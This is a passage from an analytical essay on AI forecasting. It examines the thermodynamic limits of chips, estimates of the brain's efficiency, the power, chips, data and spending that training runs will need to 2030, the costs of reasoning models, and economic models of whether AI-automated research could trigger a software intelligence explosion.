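Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and *T* is the temperature. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives the H100's efficiency as 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s per watt. A watt is one joule a second, so each operation takes about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, roughly 250 million times Landauer's minimum for one bit. If efficiency kept growing 40% a year, chips would close this gap in under sixty years, but conventional chips will have to stop improving far earlier.

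One reason is that a switch using little more than Landauer's minimum would often flip by accident, because random thermal motion carries a similar amount of energy. The chance of an accidental flip falls exponentially as the energy per switch rises. If a chip has 10¹¹ transistors that each switch 10⁹ times a second, and one error a year is acceptable, each switch needs about 63 × *k* × *T*, or 90 times Landauer's minimum. A single multiplication takes a thousand or more switches, so it needs about 100,000 times the minimum, not counting the energy used to move data.

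Moving data through wires usually takes more energy than this. To send a bit, a chip charges a wire, and some of the energy turns into heat. With typical values of 0.2 picofarads per millimetre and 0.7 volts, moving one bit one millimetre uses about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules. Moving a 16-bit number that far uses about 8 × 10⁻¹³ joules, slightly more than the H100 uses for a whole operation. The H100 achieves its efficiency only by using most numbers many times, close to where it stores them.

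Erdil, Besiroglu and their Epoch AI colleague Anson Ho estimated in 2023 how efficient conventional chips could become. They added up the minimum energy needed to switch transistors, charge wires and make up for current that leaks through transistors even when they are off. Their central estimate was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of chips at the time. If efficiency grew 40% a year, it would reach that limit in about 16 years, around 2039. Growth may slow earlier, since the last improvements before a limit are usually the hardest. Epoch AI reports that the B200, from 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100, from 2020, which is growth of just over 30% a year.

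Dettmers is therefore right that conventional chips have a limit, and that it is close enough to matter for forecasts that extend to mid-century. Cotra allowed hardware to improve by up to six orders of magnitude, but a factor of 200 is only 2.3. Her figure is for price, which cheaper manufacturing could lower further, but the cost of electricity alone would eventually stop the price of computation from falling that far. The limit matters much less to people who expect AGI within ten years. If prices fell in step with energy use, and training software doubled hardware utilisation, hardware could still supply 2.6 of the six orders of magnitude that remain in Davidson's model, but probably too slowly to matter for a date around 2030.

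Other kinds of hardware might get past this limit, but cooling alone would not. Landauer's minimum is 75 times lower at 4 kelvin than at room temperature, but even a perfect refrigerator uses 74 joules to remove one joule of heat from something that cold, which cancels the saving. Reversible computing is more promising, because Landauer's minimum applies only to erasing information. A reversible computer never discards its intermediate results, so it could in principle use less energy per step if it ran slowly. The leading AI chips do not work this way, and Dettmers can reasonably leave such machines out of a forecast for the next few years.

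### The dispute over the brain's efficiency

LessWrong users had debated these limits at length before Dettmers wrote his essay, which says that rationalists ignore them. In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than thermodynamics allows, which he saw as a reason to think that an AGI could do far more with the same energy. Jacob Cannell, who took part in the forum, disagreed, arguing that the brain is close to the practical limits of efficiency for its size and power, and that an AI running on ordinary hardware would have little room to overtake it suddenly. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* he makes a complaint close to Dettmers's, that arguments for a very fast takeoff neglect the physics of computation and the resulting engineering limits.

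Cannell's main point was that Landauer's minimum for one bit is the wrong standard, because a connection between neurons does something more like a multiplication and the brain has to carry signals over long distances. On the figures above, if the brain performs 10¹⁵ synaptic operations a second on 20 watts, each uses 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, or nearly seven million times Landauer's minimum. If each operation takes a thousand switches, and each switch needs 90 times the minimum energy, the brain is only about 75 times less efficient than it could be. Including the energy needed to move signals reduces the gap further.

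These allowances are too large, because the brain doesn't need anything like a computer's reliability. Synapses often fail to pass on a signal, and people still think clearly. The critics focused on Cannell's model of wires, which assumed a minimum energy for every nanometre a bit travels. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, replied in 2023 that the loss in a wire depends on its capacitance and on the voltage, which engineers can change, so Cannell's figure was not a law of physics. Others pointed out that thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit but none for moving it, and that optical fibre already carries signals for kilometres with very little energy. The critics were right about the physics, but Cannell's claim is more defensible as one about practical machines, since optical components are far larger than transistors and would be hard to pack as densely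 as the brain's connections.

Another reader asked why energy efficiency should limit a takeoff, since minds could be better designed in many other ways. Cannell answered that he meant efficiency in general. If chips had stopped improving and the brain already made the best possible use of each operation, training an AGI would take at least 10²⁴ FLOP, and neither software nor hardware could improve much. This assumption about the brain is much stronger than assuming it uses energy efficiently, since a brain that wasted almost no energy could still learn by a poor method.

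The computing power needed to run an AI affects what it could do in the world. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* concedes that if controlling each robot in real time took 10,000 high-end GPUs, the idea of AIs replacing people with robots would be basically unworkable. At about 1,000 watts per chip, each robot would need 10 megawatts, so a million of them would use more electricity than the world generates. The post expects the true requirement to be vastly smaller.

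How efficient the brain is depends mostly on how much computation it does, which nobody knows. Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is wide enough to make the brain either worse than an H100 or thousands of times better:

| Brain's speed | Operations per joule at 20 watts | Compared with an H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's range | 5 × 10¹¹ | About a third |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the middle | 5 × 10¹³ | 36 times |
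| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 3,600 times |
| 10²¹ FLOP/s, Dettmers's 2015 estimate | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 36 million times |

Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain's abilities. If so, the limit that Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu calculated for conventional chips is nearly 100 times the brain's efficiency. Even if matching the brain takes the amount of computation at the top of the range, conventional chips could roughly equal its efficiency. The comparison is loose, because it counts a 4-bit operation on a chip as equal to one operation in a brain, but it doesn't support the idea that silicon must be far less efficient than the brain.

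Dettmers's estimate would put the brain 10,000 times beyond the same limit. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts can erase at most 6.7 × 10²¹ bits a second, or about seven bits for each of his 10²¹ operations. An ordinary multiplication of two 16-bit numbers erases more than that. The brain therefore almost certainly doesn't perform that many operations, even if a computer would need them to imitate every part of a neuron.

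## Whether chips, electricity and money can keep pace

Better chips explain only part of the growth in AI's computing power. Each year, chip performance per dollar has risen by about a third, while the compute used for the largest training runs has grown four- or fivefold. Most of the difference comes from companies buying more chips, so forecasters who extend the trend assume that manufacturers can make those chips, that there will be enough electricity to run them and that someone will pay for them.

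### Four limits on the largest training run

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until the end of the decade. The largest runs at the time used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so six more years at that pace would lead to about 2 × 10²⁹, or 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. The study estimated how large a run each of four constraints would allow:

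| Constraint | Largest possible run in 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Electricity, with training spread over several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays inside and between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible, and that electricity would likely run short first, followed by chips.

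The electricity estimate starts from the roughly 40 gigawatts (GW) that American data centres could draw in 2024. Growth of 15% a year would raise this to about 90 GW by 2030. Ordinary work such as web services would need 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The best-supplied AI company might control a third of that and put 80% of its share into one training run, which would then draw about 8 GW. The largest American power station, the Grand Coulee dam, has a capacity of 6.8 GW, so the company would probably have to train at several sites at once.

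Distance between the sites is not a serious obstacle. The sites have to exchange model updates after each batch of data, which takes at least 110 milliseconds over an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre. A 300-day training run has time for about 240 million exchanges, enough for 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

Power stations are also cheap compared with the chips they supply. An H100 cost about $30,000, and Epoch AI calculated that building gas plants and buying fuel to power one would add around 20% to that, rising to 40% by 2030 because chips get cheaper faster than they get more efficient. But spending more doesn't shorten the delays much. New American power plants waited an average of five years for a grid connection, transmission lines took about ten years to complete, and transformers took up to two years to arrive. A company can avoid some of these delays by building gas turbines or solar panels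 beside the data centre, which takes less than two years.

Epoch AI estimated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need the equivalent of almost 20 million H100s. If one company could get a fifth of the world's supply, manufacturers would have to produce about 100 million. The bottlenecks in 2024 were high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and the packaging process that joins it to the processor. Silicon was not scarce, since the two million H100s that analysts expected that year would take up only about 5% of the relevant production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI expected chip output to grow by 30% to 100% a year.

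The data limit follows from two rules of thumb. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, and a model makes the best use of its compute when it trains on about 20 tokens per parameter. The indexed web contains roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ tokens of text, enough for a model with 2.5 × 10¹³ parameters:

**6 × (2.5 × 10¹³) × (5 × 10¹⁴) = 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP**

Images and video could roughly triple the data, which would allow a training run about ten times larger. Text written by AI might add more, but producing it could take as much compute as the training.

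Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on LessWrong, expects good text to run out sooner. In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), he points out that many recent models activate only a small share of their parameters for each token. This saves compute but requires more data, perhaps 240 tokens per active parameter. A training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would then need 1,400 trillion tokens. To supply them, developers might have to repeat 100 trillion usable tokens 14 times, although the benefit of repetition begins to fall after about five.

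Reinforcement learning may avoid part of this problem. According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025), the developers of the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek R1 started from tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems, and the model generated trillions of tokens while practising on them. This works well where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. It is less clear how a model could practise work that an expert has to judge.

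### The electricity for a single run

The 2024 study based its power estimate on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had trained on 16,000 H100s. With cooling and other equipment, each chip needed 1,700 watts, or about 27 megawatts (MW) in total. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger, and with the same equipment and schedule it would need 136 GW, more than a quarter of average American electricity production. Epoch AI expected three changes to reduce this. Chips would become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic would halve the energy per operation, and training runs would last three times as long:

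**27.2 MW × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5.7 GW**

The assumption of longer runs now looks doubtful. *AI in 2030* cites reports that the leading companies' training runs have settled at about two months, since a run that starts later with better methods may overtake a longer one. Without the factor of three, the estimate rises to 17 GW. But the efficiency of leading chips has grown 40% a year, faster than the 28% that the study assumed. Over six years, efficiency then improves by a factor of 7.5 instead of four, which lowers the estimate to about 9 GW.

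Later projections fall in the same range. *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, puts the largest run of 2030 at 10²⁹ FLOP and about 10 GW. A joint paper by Epoch AI and EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry, gives 4 to 16 GW. All of these figures come from Epoch AI extending much the same trends, so their agreement adds little support. The joint paper warns that it did not model in detail whether anyone could supply the power, particularly at the upper end.

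The whole AI industry would need far more power than a single training run. Epoch AI and EPRI consider it plausible that AI will use more than 50 GW in the United States by 2030, approaching 5% of the country's generating capacity. Growth of that size is difficult but not unprecedented, since the country added a net 250 GW of gas plants between 2000 and 2010. Delivering several gigawatts to a few places within three or four years is harder.

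### What companies have built since

In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 MW. If a training run had to fit on one site, the largest site would have to grow about 1.4-fold a year to reach 4 GW by the end of 2030, or 1.9-fold to reach 16 GW. The power used by the largest training runs has grown faster than either rate, at roughly 2.1-fold a year.

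Spending has also kept up. *AI in 2030* expected the hardware for the largest training run of 2030 to cost about $200 billion. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, up 77% from the previous year, according to Financial Times figures reported by Tom's Hardware. At that level of spending, $200 billion for one company's hardware in 2030 no longer seems excessive, although only part of the money buys AI chips, and those chips serve customers as well as training runs.

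AI companies rarely publish how much compute they use, so outsiders have to infer it from prices and hardware. Nesov estimates in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* that the largest models of 2026 took about 10²⁷ FLOP and 300 MW to train. If he is right, training compute is on trend, since fourfold annual growth from 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 would give 8 × 10²⁶ in 2026. He expects a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, using 10 GW, in 2031, a year later than Epoch AI projected in 2024. Reaching that would require growth of about 2.9-fold a year from 2026.

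The trend had looked weaker in 2025. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 with about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but Nesov believes that GPT-5, its next flagship, was the older GPT-4o with additional reinforcement learning. In that case, OpenAI used much less compute than it had for GPT-4.5 in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, took such evidence as a sign that the expansion of pre-training, which he considered the main source of progress, had "stalled out".

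In a comment in the LessWrong discussion *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, Nesov suggests another explanation, that companies could train larger models but could not yet serve them cheaply. A model runs efficiently only if its parameters fit in the memory of a group of closely connected chips. By his figures, a group of Nvidia's older chips holds 0.6 to 1.4 terabytes, while a rack of Blackwell chips holds 14 to 20. Companies installed those racks in large numbers only in 2026. He estimates that GPT-5 had perhaps 600 billion parameters, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both from 2026, have 10 to 20 trillion.

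If these guesses are roughly right, a shortage of suitable memory delayed larger models by about a year. Memory may well cause more delays. In 2024, manufacturers had already sold nearly all their high-bandwidth memory until 2026, and much of their growth came from converting capacity previously used for ordinary memory.

Dettmers wrote in December 2025 that scaling had one or two years left. Data centres and budgets grew over the following year, and models probably grew much larger, so his shorter estimate was wrong. His longer estimate runs to the end of 2027. *AI in 2030* found that the spending plans of AI developers and chipmakers were consistent with continued scaling until 2028, and these companies have since raised them. A halt by the end of 2027 would probably require a financial crash, a war or a government order, none of which is a physical limit. His point that each step costs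 several times as much as the last is more persuasive for the years after 2028.

### When spending has to slow

If $725 billion of annual spending kept growing by 77% a year, it would exceed current world output in under nine years. Companies will have to slow their spending growth before then. Once spending grows only as fast as the economy, compute can grow only about 3% a year faster than the price-performance of chips.

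*Slowdown After 2028* puts dates on this argument. Between 2022 and 2026, by Nesov's figures, the computing speed of the largest training system grew about 160-fold, or 3.55-fold a year. The cost of such a system rose from $4–5 billion in 2024 to $22–28 billion in 2026. At the same rate, it would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he calls borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks nobody will pay unless AI has become enormously more useful. If funding then stays flat, only better price-performance remains, at about 1.4-fold a year:

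| | Growth in compute per year | Time for a tenfold increase | Time for a 2,000-fold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| While funding grows | 3.55-fold | 1.8 years | 6 years |
| After funding stops growing | 1.4-fold | 6.8 years | 22 to 23 years |

Repeating the increase from 2022 to 2028 would therefore take until about 2050. Unlike Dettmers, Nesov expects AI progress to slow rather than stop, because chips would still be getting cheaper.

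Commenters on the post thought Nesov had exaggerated the slowdown. One noted that Nvidia's profit margin could shrink once demand growth slowed, cutting the price of a data centre by 30–60%. Nesov replied that this could happen only once and would save less than three years out of 22. Another commenter counted chips instead of dollars, and expected production to grow 1.3-fold a year and chip performance 1.2-fold. Compute would then grow 1.56-fold a year, and the second 2,000-fold increase would arrive around 2045. This estimate is close to Nesov's, and both imply that compute would grow about a third as fast as before on a logarithmic scale.

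When the slowdown begins depends on revenue, which has grown since Nesov wrote. If a $770 billion system lasts four years, it costs about $190 billion a year. An owner that could spend half its revenue on the system would need revenue of about $385 billion a year, six times Anthropic's annualised revenue in July 2026. Anthropic would reach that by the end of 2030 if its revenue grew 50% a year, and AI companies have recently been growing much faster. A 2030 system on that scale is therefore more plausible than it looked in early 2025, though its owner would have to raise most of the money before the revenue arrived. Nesov has noted that his figures leave out most of the buildings and power equipment, which would raise the cost by more than half. Two more years on the same trend would bring the cost of the chips alone to over $4 trillion, so even very good sales would only postpone the slowdown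 to the early 2030s. To avoid it for longer, AI would have to make the economy grow much faster.

By October 2026, Nesov had shifted his attention from training compute to the size of the models that hardware can serve. He thinks models with 2 trillion parameters became possible in 2025 and models with 20 trillion in 2026, and he expects 200 trillion in 2028 and 2,000 trillion in 2032. These tenfold increases take one, two and four years. If each brings a similar improvement, progress from size alone has already passed its fastest point. He makes an exception for an algorithmic breakthrough, such as a model that keeps learning while people use it.

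How much a slowdown in physical compute delays a forecast depends on how much algorithmic progress slows too. At present rates, compute and algorithms together would supply the six orders of magnitude still missing in Davidson's model by late 2032. If physical compute grows at its present rate through 2028 and then only 1.4-fold a year, while algorithms still improve threefold a year, the date moves to about 2035. If algorithmic progress also falls to 1.5-fold a year after 2028, the date moves to about 2041.

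Algorithmic progress would probably not slow immediately. One of Nesov's commenters guessed that if companies stopped adding compute and staff today, progress would take two or three years to fall to half its present rate, because researchers would learn to use what they had more carefully. That delay would put the halving between 2035 and 2041, unless AI was doing much of the research by then.

Nesov also argues that most algorithmic progress helps only the models and tests of its time, whereas cheaper chips help every later model. If so, calculations that multiply yearly gains together overstate effective compute. Similarly, a farm that grows ten times as many apples one year, ten times as many oranges the next and ten times as many pears the year after has not increased its total harvest a thousandfold. A reader replied that major improvements, including the transformer and reinforcement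 learning for reasoning, have kept helping at larger scales. Both kinds of progress exist, but nobody has separated them well enough to say how much of the threefold rate lasts.

### Whether longer reasoning costs too much

Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to work through a problem in writing before answering. These models usually do better when they write more. Ord (2025) argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that this kind of progress will be much more expensive than the kind it replaced, and that the expense should lengthen timelines.

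Ord's evidence comes from charts OpenAI published of its models' scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. Giving the model o1 100 times as much compute to answer the questions raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Giving it 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. Ord concludes that the rise from 20% to 80% would take two 100-fold increases in training, or 10,000 times as much. A chart for the later model o3 supports his estimate, since a 10,000-fold increase raised the score from about 26% to 88%.

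Companies could afford these increases because they started with very little reinforcement learning. If it uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase adds only 9% to the total. When the two are equal, a tenfold increase makes the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive. Ord therefore expects most further gains to come from longer reasoning, which a company pays for every time somebody uses the model. Training costs can be spread over all uses, so a $1 billion training run adds a dollar per task over a billion tasks and ten cents per task over ten billion. The cost of reasoning per task doesn't fall as more people use the model.

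In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord examined whether running costs were already a problem, using a METR chart of how much each model could do for a given amount of money. He divided the cost of a task by the number of hours a person would need for it. On this measure, a human software engineer cost $120 an hour. AI models at their most economical ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 to $40 for o3, but they became far more expensive near the limit of their abilities. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, half of which it failed. o3 cost $350 an hour on 90-minute tasks.

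Models with longer time horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. If that continues, METR's trend will show when AI can first do a task, but employers will have to wait longer before AI is worth using for it. Ord calls the evidence moderate. The chart covered only a few models, and he suspected that the prices for OpenAI's models were several times too high because METR had estimated them from o1's price.

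Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects that a higher bill doesn't necessarily mean worse value, since longer tasks also cost more when people do them. If an AI does a one-hour task for $10 and an eight-hour task for $80, each costs a twelfth of what Ord's human engineer would charge. AI becomes less competitive only if its cost rises as a share of the human cost. Ord's hourly figures already allow for this, so the objection doesn't refute them. It does show that better data would need to establish whether each new model can do longer tasks at the same low share of human cost or only at a larger one.

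Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that high running costs don't last. It estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. If a complex job costs $50,000 when an AI can first do it, the fastest of these rates would bring the price down to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. Costs fall because developers train small models to imitate large ones, teach models to reason more concisely, and run them on better chips.

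According to the reply, the factor of 10,000 is also uncertain, because Ord read it from a few points on charts whose scales OpenAI had partly removed. In another study, an improved method of reinforcement learning gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as a standard one. Doubling that gain would shrink Ord's 10,000-fold increase to 100-fold. The study used far less compute than OpenAI does, so it shows only that Ord's number could change a great deal.

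The price per token has fallen sharply for models that reach a fixed test score, but it has risen for the best models. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* cites an earlier Epoch AI finding that the price for a fixed score fell between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year. Epoch AI now considers that finding poor evidence, because it ignores how long models reason and because developers may have tuned cheap models to the tests. According to Nesov, OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5.1, $14 for GPT-5.2 and $30 for GPT-5.5.

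A customer pays the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens a task takes, and the two can move in opposite directions. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost nearly three times as much, but the whole test cost about a third of what it had eight months earlier. That is equivalent to a fivefold fall per year, at the bottom of Epoch AI's range.

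On these figures, the obstacle Ord found is temporary. A task that costs 100 times too much when AI first manages it would become affordable after two or three years. The delay could be longer for difficult, open-ended work because, as Epoch AI accepts, small models trained to imitate large ones tend to be brittle and do better on tests than in use. Epoch AI also thinks a model below a certain size probably cannot be a good general agent, however well its developers train it.

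Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches models anything new. *Slowdown After 2028* cites an experiment in which models tried each problem many times. The trained models did better than the original ones when both had only a few attempts, but the original models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts. This suggests that training had made the models more reliable at things they could already sometimes do. If that is generally true, progress depends on pre-training, and a slowdown in compute would slow it more. Epoch AI disagrees, and says that reinforcement learning has let models do some tasks, including many of METR's, that earlier models could not do with any amount of reasoning. The experiment used little training by 2026 standards, so it is weak evidence about today's largest models.

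High running costs also give companies a reason to keep training larger models. According to *AI in 2030*, using ten times as much compute for training can cut the compute needed to run a model roughly tenfold at the same level of ability. A company that uses 100 units of compute to run its models and one to train them could therefore get the same results with ten units of each, about a fifth of the original total. As reasoning takes up more of the world's chips, better-trained models save more, which increases the pressure to build the next, more expensive training system.

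## Whether AI can speed up AI research without more computers

Growth in spending on chips will probably slow by the early 2030s, so fast progress after that would need another source. Yudkowsky expected AI to provide it by improving its own software. Economists and forecasters have since turned his idea into models whose main quantities are measurable. They use these models to estimate whether progress would speed up or fade if AI did all the research at an AI company with a fixed stock of chips. If it sped up, the result would be a software intelligence explosion.

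### Why the returns to research matter

The answer depends mostly on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research done so far doubles. Suppose *r* is 1.25. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/1.25), or 1.74, times as much research as the last. But doubling efficiency also lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so the next doubling takes 1.74 ÷ 2, or 0.87, of the time. In general:

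**time for one doubling ÷ time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2**

If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 0.87 times as long as the last, the total time for any number of doublings stays below 6 ÷ (1 − 0.87), or about 46 months. If *r* is 0.83, each doubling needs 2.3 times as much research as the last and takes 1.15 times as long, so progress slows down. The dividing line is *r* = 1, where extra researchers exactly make up for the growing difficulty of the research.

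| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 20 months | Accelerates |
| 1.25 | 0.87 times as long | 35 months | Accelerates |
| 1 | The same | 5 years | Steady |
| 0.83 | 1.15 times as long | 10 years | Slows |

The growth in the top two rows can't continue forever, because efficiency would become infinite at a finite date. As software approaches its limits, *r* must eventually fall below 1, but a software intelligence explosion only requires *r* to stay above 1 long enough to produce large efficiency gains.

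Replacing human researchers with AI would also cause an immediate jump in speed, whatever the value of *r*. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that the new workforce might equal 20 million researchers. They divide the roughly 10¹³ tokens OpenAI can generate each day by the roughly 5 × 10⁵ tokens a model used on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. The true number could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models, and that every chip now serving customers would run AI researchers instead. Even 1% of that workforce would be far larger than the present research staff of any company, as the leading ones employ only thousands.

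### Thorstad's objection from harder ideas

Thorstad doubts the singularity hypothesis partly because good ideas get harder to find. His main example is Moore's law, the doubling of chip density every two years, which took about 18 times as much research effort to sustain in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. He argues that if a self-improving AI faced the same decline in research productivity, its growth would slow even if each generation were better at research than the last. He also thinks the burden of proof lies with those who predict accelerating growth, because quantities rarely keep accelerating for long.

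The trend in chips is less damaging to the hypothesis than it looks. In about forty years, density doubled roughly 20 times, while research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. On these figures, each doubling of effort brought nearly five doublings of density (*r* was nearly 5), even though research became much harder. Research productivity can therefore decline while *r* stays well above 1, as long as the decline is slow enough.

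However, AI wouldn't necessarily get the same return as the *r* of 5 for chips. Chan and colleagues point out that the study behind the 18-fold figure measured all research spending, including equipment. In a software intelligence explosion only the labour grows, so the relevant *r* is lower. Thorstad's example also comes from hardware, and software could run out of improvements earlier or later than chips did.

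Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady gains in performance at tasks such as chess and Go, so doubling efficiency might add little intelligence. The simple model avoids this problem by counting researchers instead of measuring intelligence, since doubling efficiency lets a company run twice as many copies of an AI researcher at the same level of ability. But if the remaining problems require a more intelligent researcher, a million extra copies might achieve little, and progress would again depend on how much intelligence the gains in efficiency add.

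### Estimates for AI software

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, whose earlier takeoff model included hardware, used data on software to answer the argument that new ideas get harder to find in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They compared how fast software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. They concluded that efficiency likely doubles more often than research effort, which would probably put *r* above 1.

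Eth and Davidson first had to estimate how fast software was improving. Epoch AI had estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of five to 14 months. Another analysis found that the cost of running a language model halved every 3.6 months. The first figure leaves out improvements made after training, such as better prompts and tools, while the second includes cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson settled on a doubling time of about six months for the efficiency of both training and running models.

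In one study of algorithms outside AI, close to half of the classes of algorithm hardly became more efficient on large problems over several decades, while about a quarter doubled in efficiency more than once a year. Language models have clearly been in the fast group so far. The slow group shows that a field of software can stop improving, although it doesn't show when AI will.

Chan and colleagues use estimates by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and the economist Parker Whitfill. The central values for *r* in three subfields of AI research were between 1.2 and 1.9, all high enough for acceleration. But the 90% intervals were 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and only the last excludes a slowdown. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who published papers in each subfield. This misses people in neighbouring fields whose ideas were useful, and Chan and colleagues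 note that the estimates could be too high or too low as a result.

Chan and colleagues calculate what these values would imply if nothing else slowed progress. They start with efficiency doubling every 4.5 months and find that each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times faster than today.

That result depends on a second assumption as well as on *r*. Economists often write the model as:

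**growth in efficiency = efficiency^(1 − β) × labour^λ**

Here β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, λ measures how much a larger workforce speeds up discovery at any one moment, and *r* is λ ÷ β. Chan and colleagues use the averages of Ho and Whitfill's central values, 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes discovery 2.6 times as fast. That is hard to believe, because researchers duplicate one another's work and some problems have to be solved in order. If λ is 0.7 and *r* is unchanged, there is still an explosion, but the tenfold acceleration takes about 32 months instead of 17.

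In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated how far such an explosion might go. They gave about a 60% chance that it would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one. These scenarios are much more moderate than an AI becoming superintelligent over a weekend, though three years of recent progress in one year would still be a great deal.

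Their answer depends on how much room software has left to improve, which nobody can observe. They interviewed people about how much more efficient than a human brain an AI could become, and asked others to review the guesses. In the LessWrong discussion, one author accepted a reader's complaint that their range for this limit was far too narrow. A wider range would give more probability to very dramatic explosions, and could also give more to small ones if it extended to lower limits than they had assumed.

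### Whether fixed compute would hold back more researchers

All of these estimates treat research as thinking done by people or AIs. But AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and in a software intelligence explosion the number of chips doesn't grow, so a million new researchers might spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

How serious this is depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. A standard formula, with equal weight on the two inputs, is:

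**research output = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ**

The elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is σ, and compute, labour and output all start at 1. Labour then rises a hundredfold while compute stays fixed. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and output rises to 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 100), or about 2. If σ is 2, ρ is ½ and output rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)², or about 30.

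| Elasticity | Output with 4 times the labour | With 100 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | Unlimited |
| 2 | 2.3 | 30 | Unlimited |

When the elasticity is below 1, compute and labour are complements, and no amount of labour can raise output above a certain ceiling. When it is above 1, they are substitutes and there is no ceiling. At 0.9, the ceiling is 512 times present output, which allows enormous acceleration before compute stops it. At 0.5, compute would stop the acceleration almost immediately. People who debate the question tend to treat 1 as the deciding value, which is right only in the very long run.

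*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first serious attempt to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers at leading AI companies. It uses 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, then compute can probably substitute for researchers.

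Their first calculation gave an elasticity of 2.58. On this estimate, researchers can replace compute quite easily, perhaps by choosing experiments more carefully, so a software intelligence explosion looks possible.

In their second calculation, Whitfill and Wu counted experiments instead of raw compute. Useful experiments may have to grow as leading models do, so they divided each company's research compute by its training compute to estimate how many near-frontier experiments it could run. The price of one such experiment has risen faster than wages. They estimated an elasticity of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

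In that second case, better algorithms don't relieve the shortage either. They reduce the compute needed for a given experiment, but they also let the company train a better leading model on the same chips, so experiments to improve that model need as much compute as before. Whitfill and Wu show that progress would then explode only if it could also explode with a fixed number of human researchers, which they find implausible.

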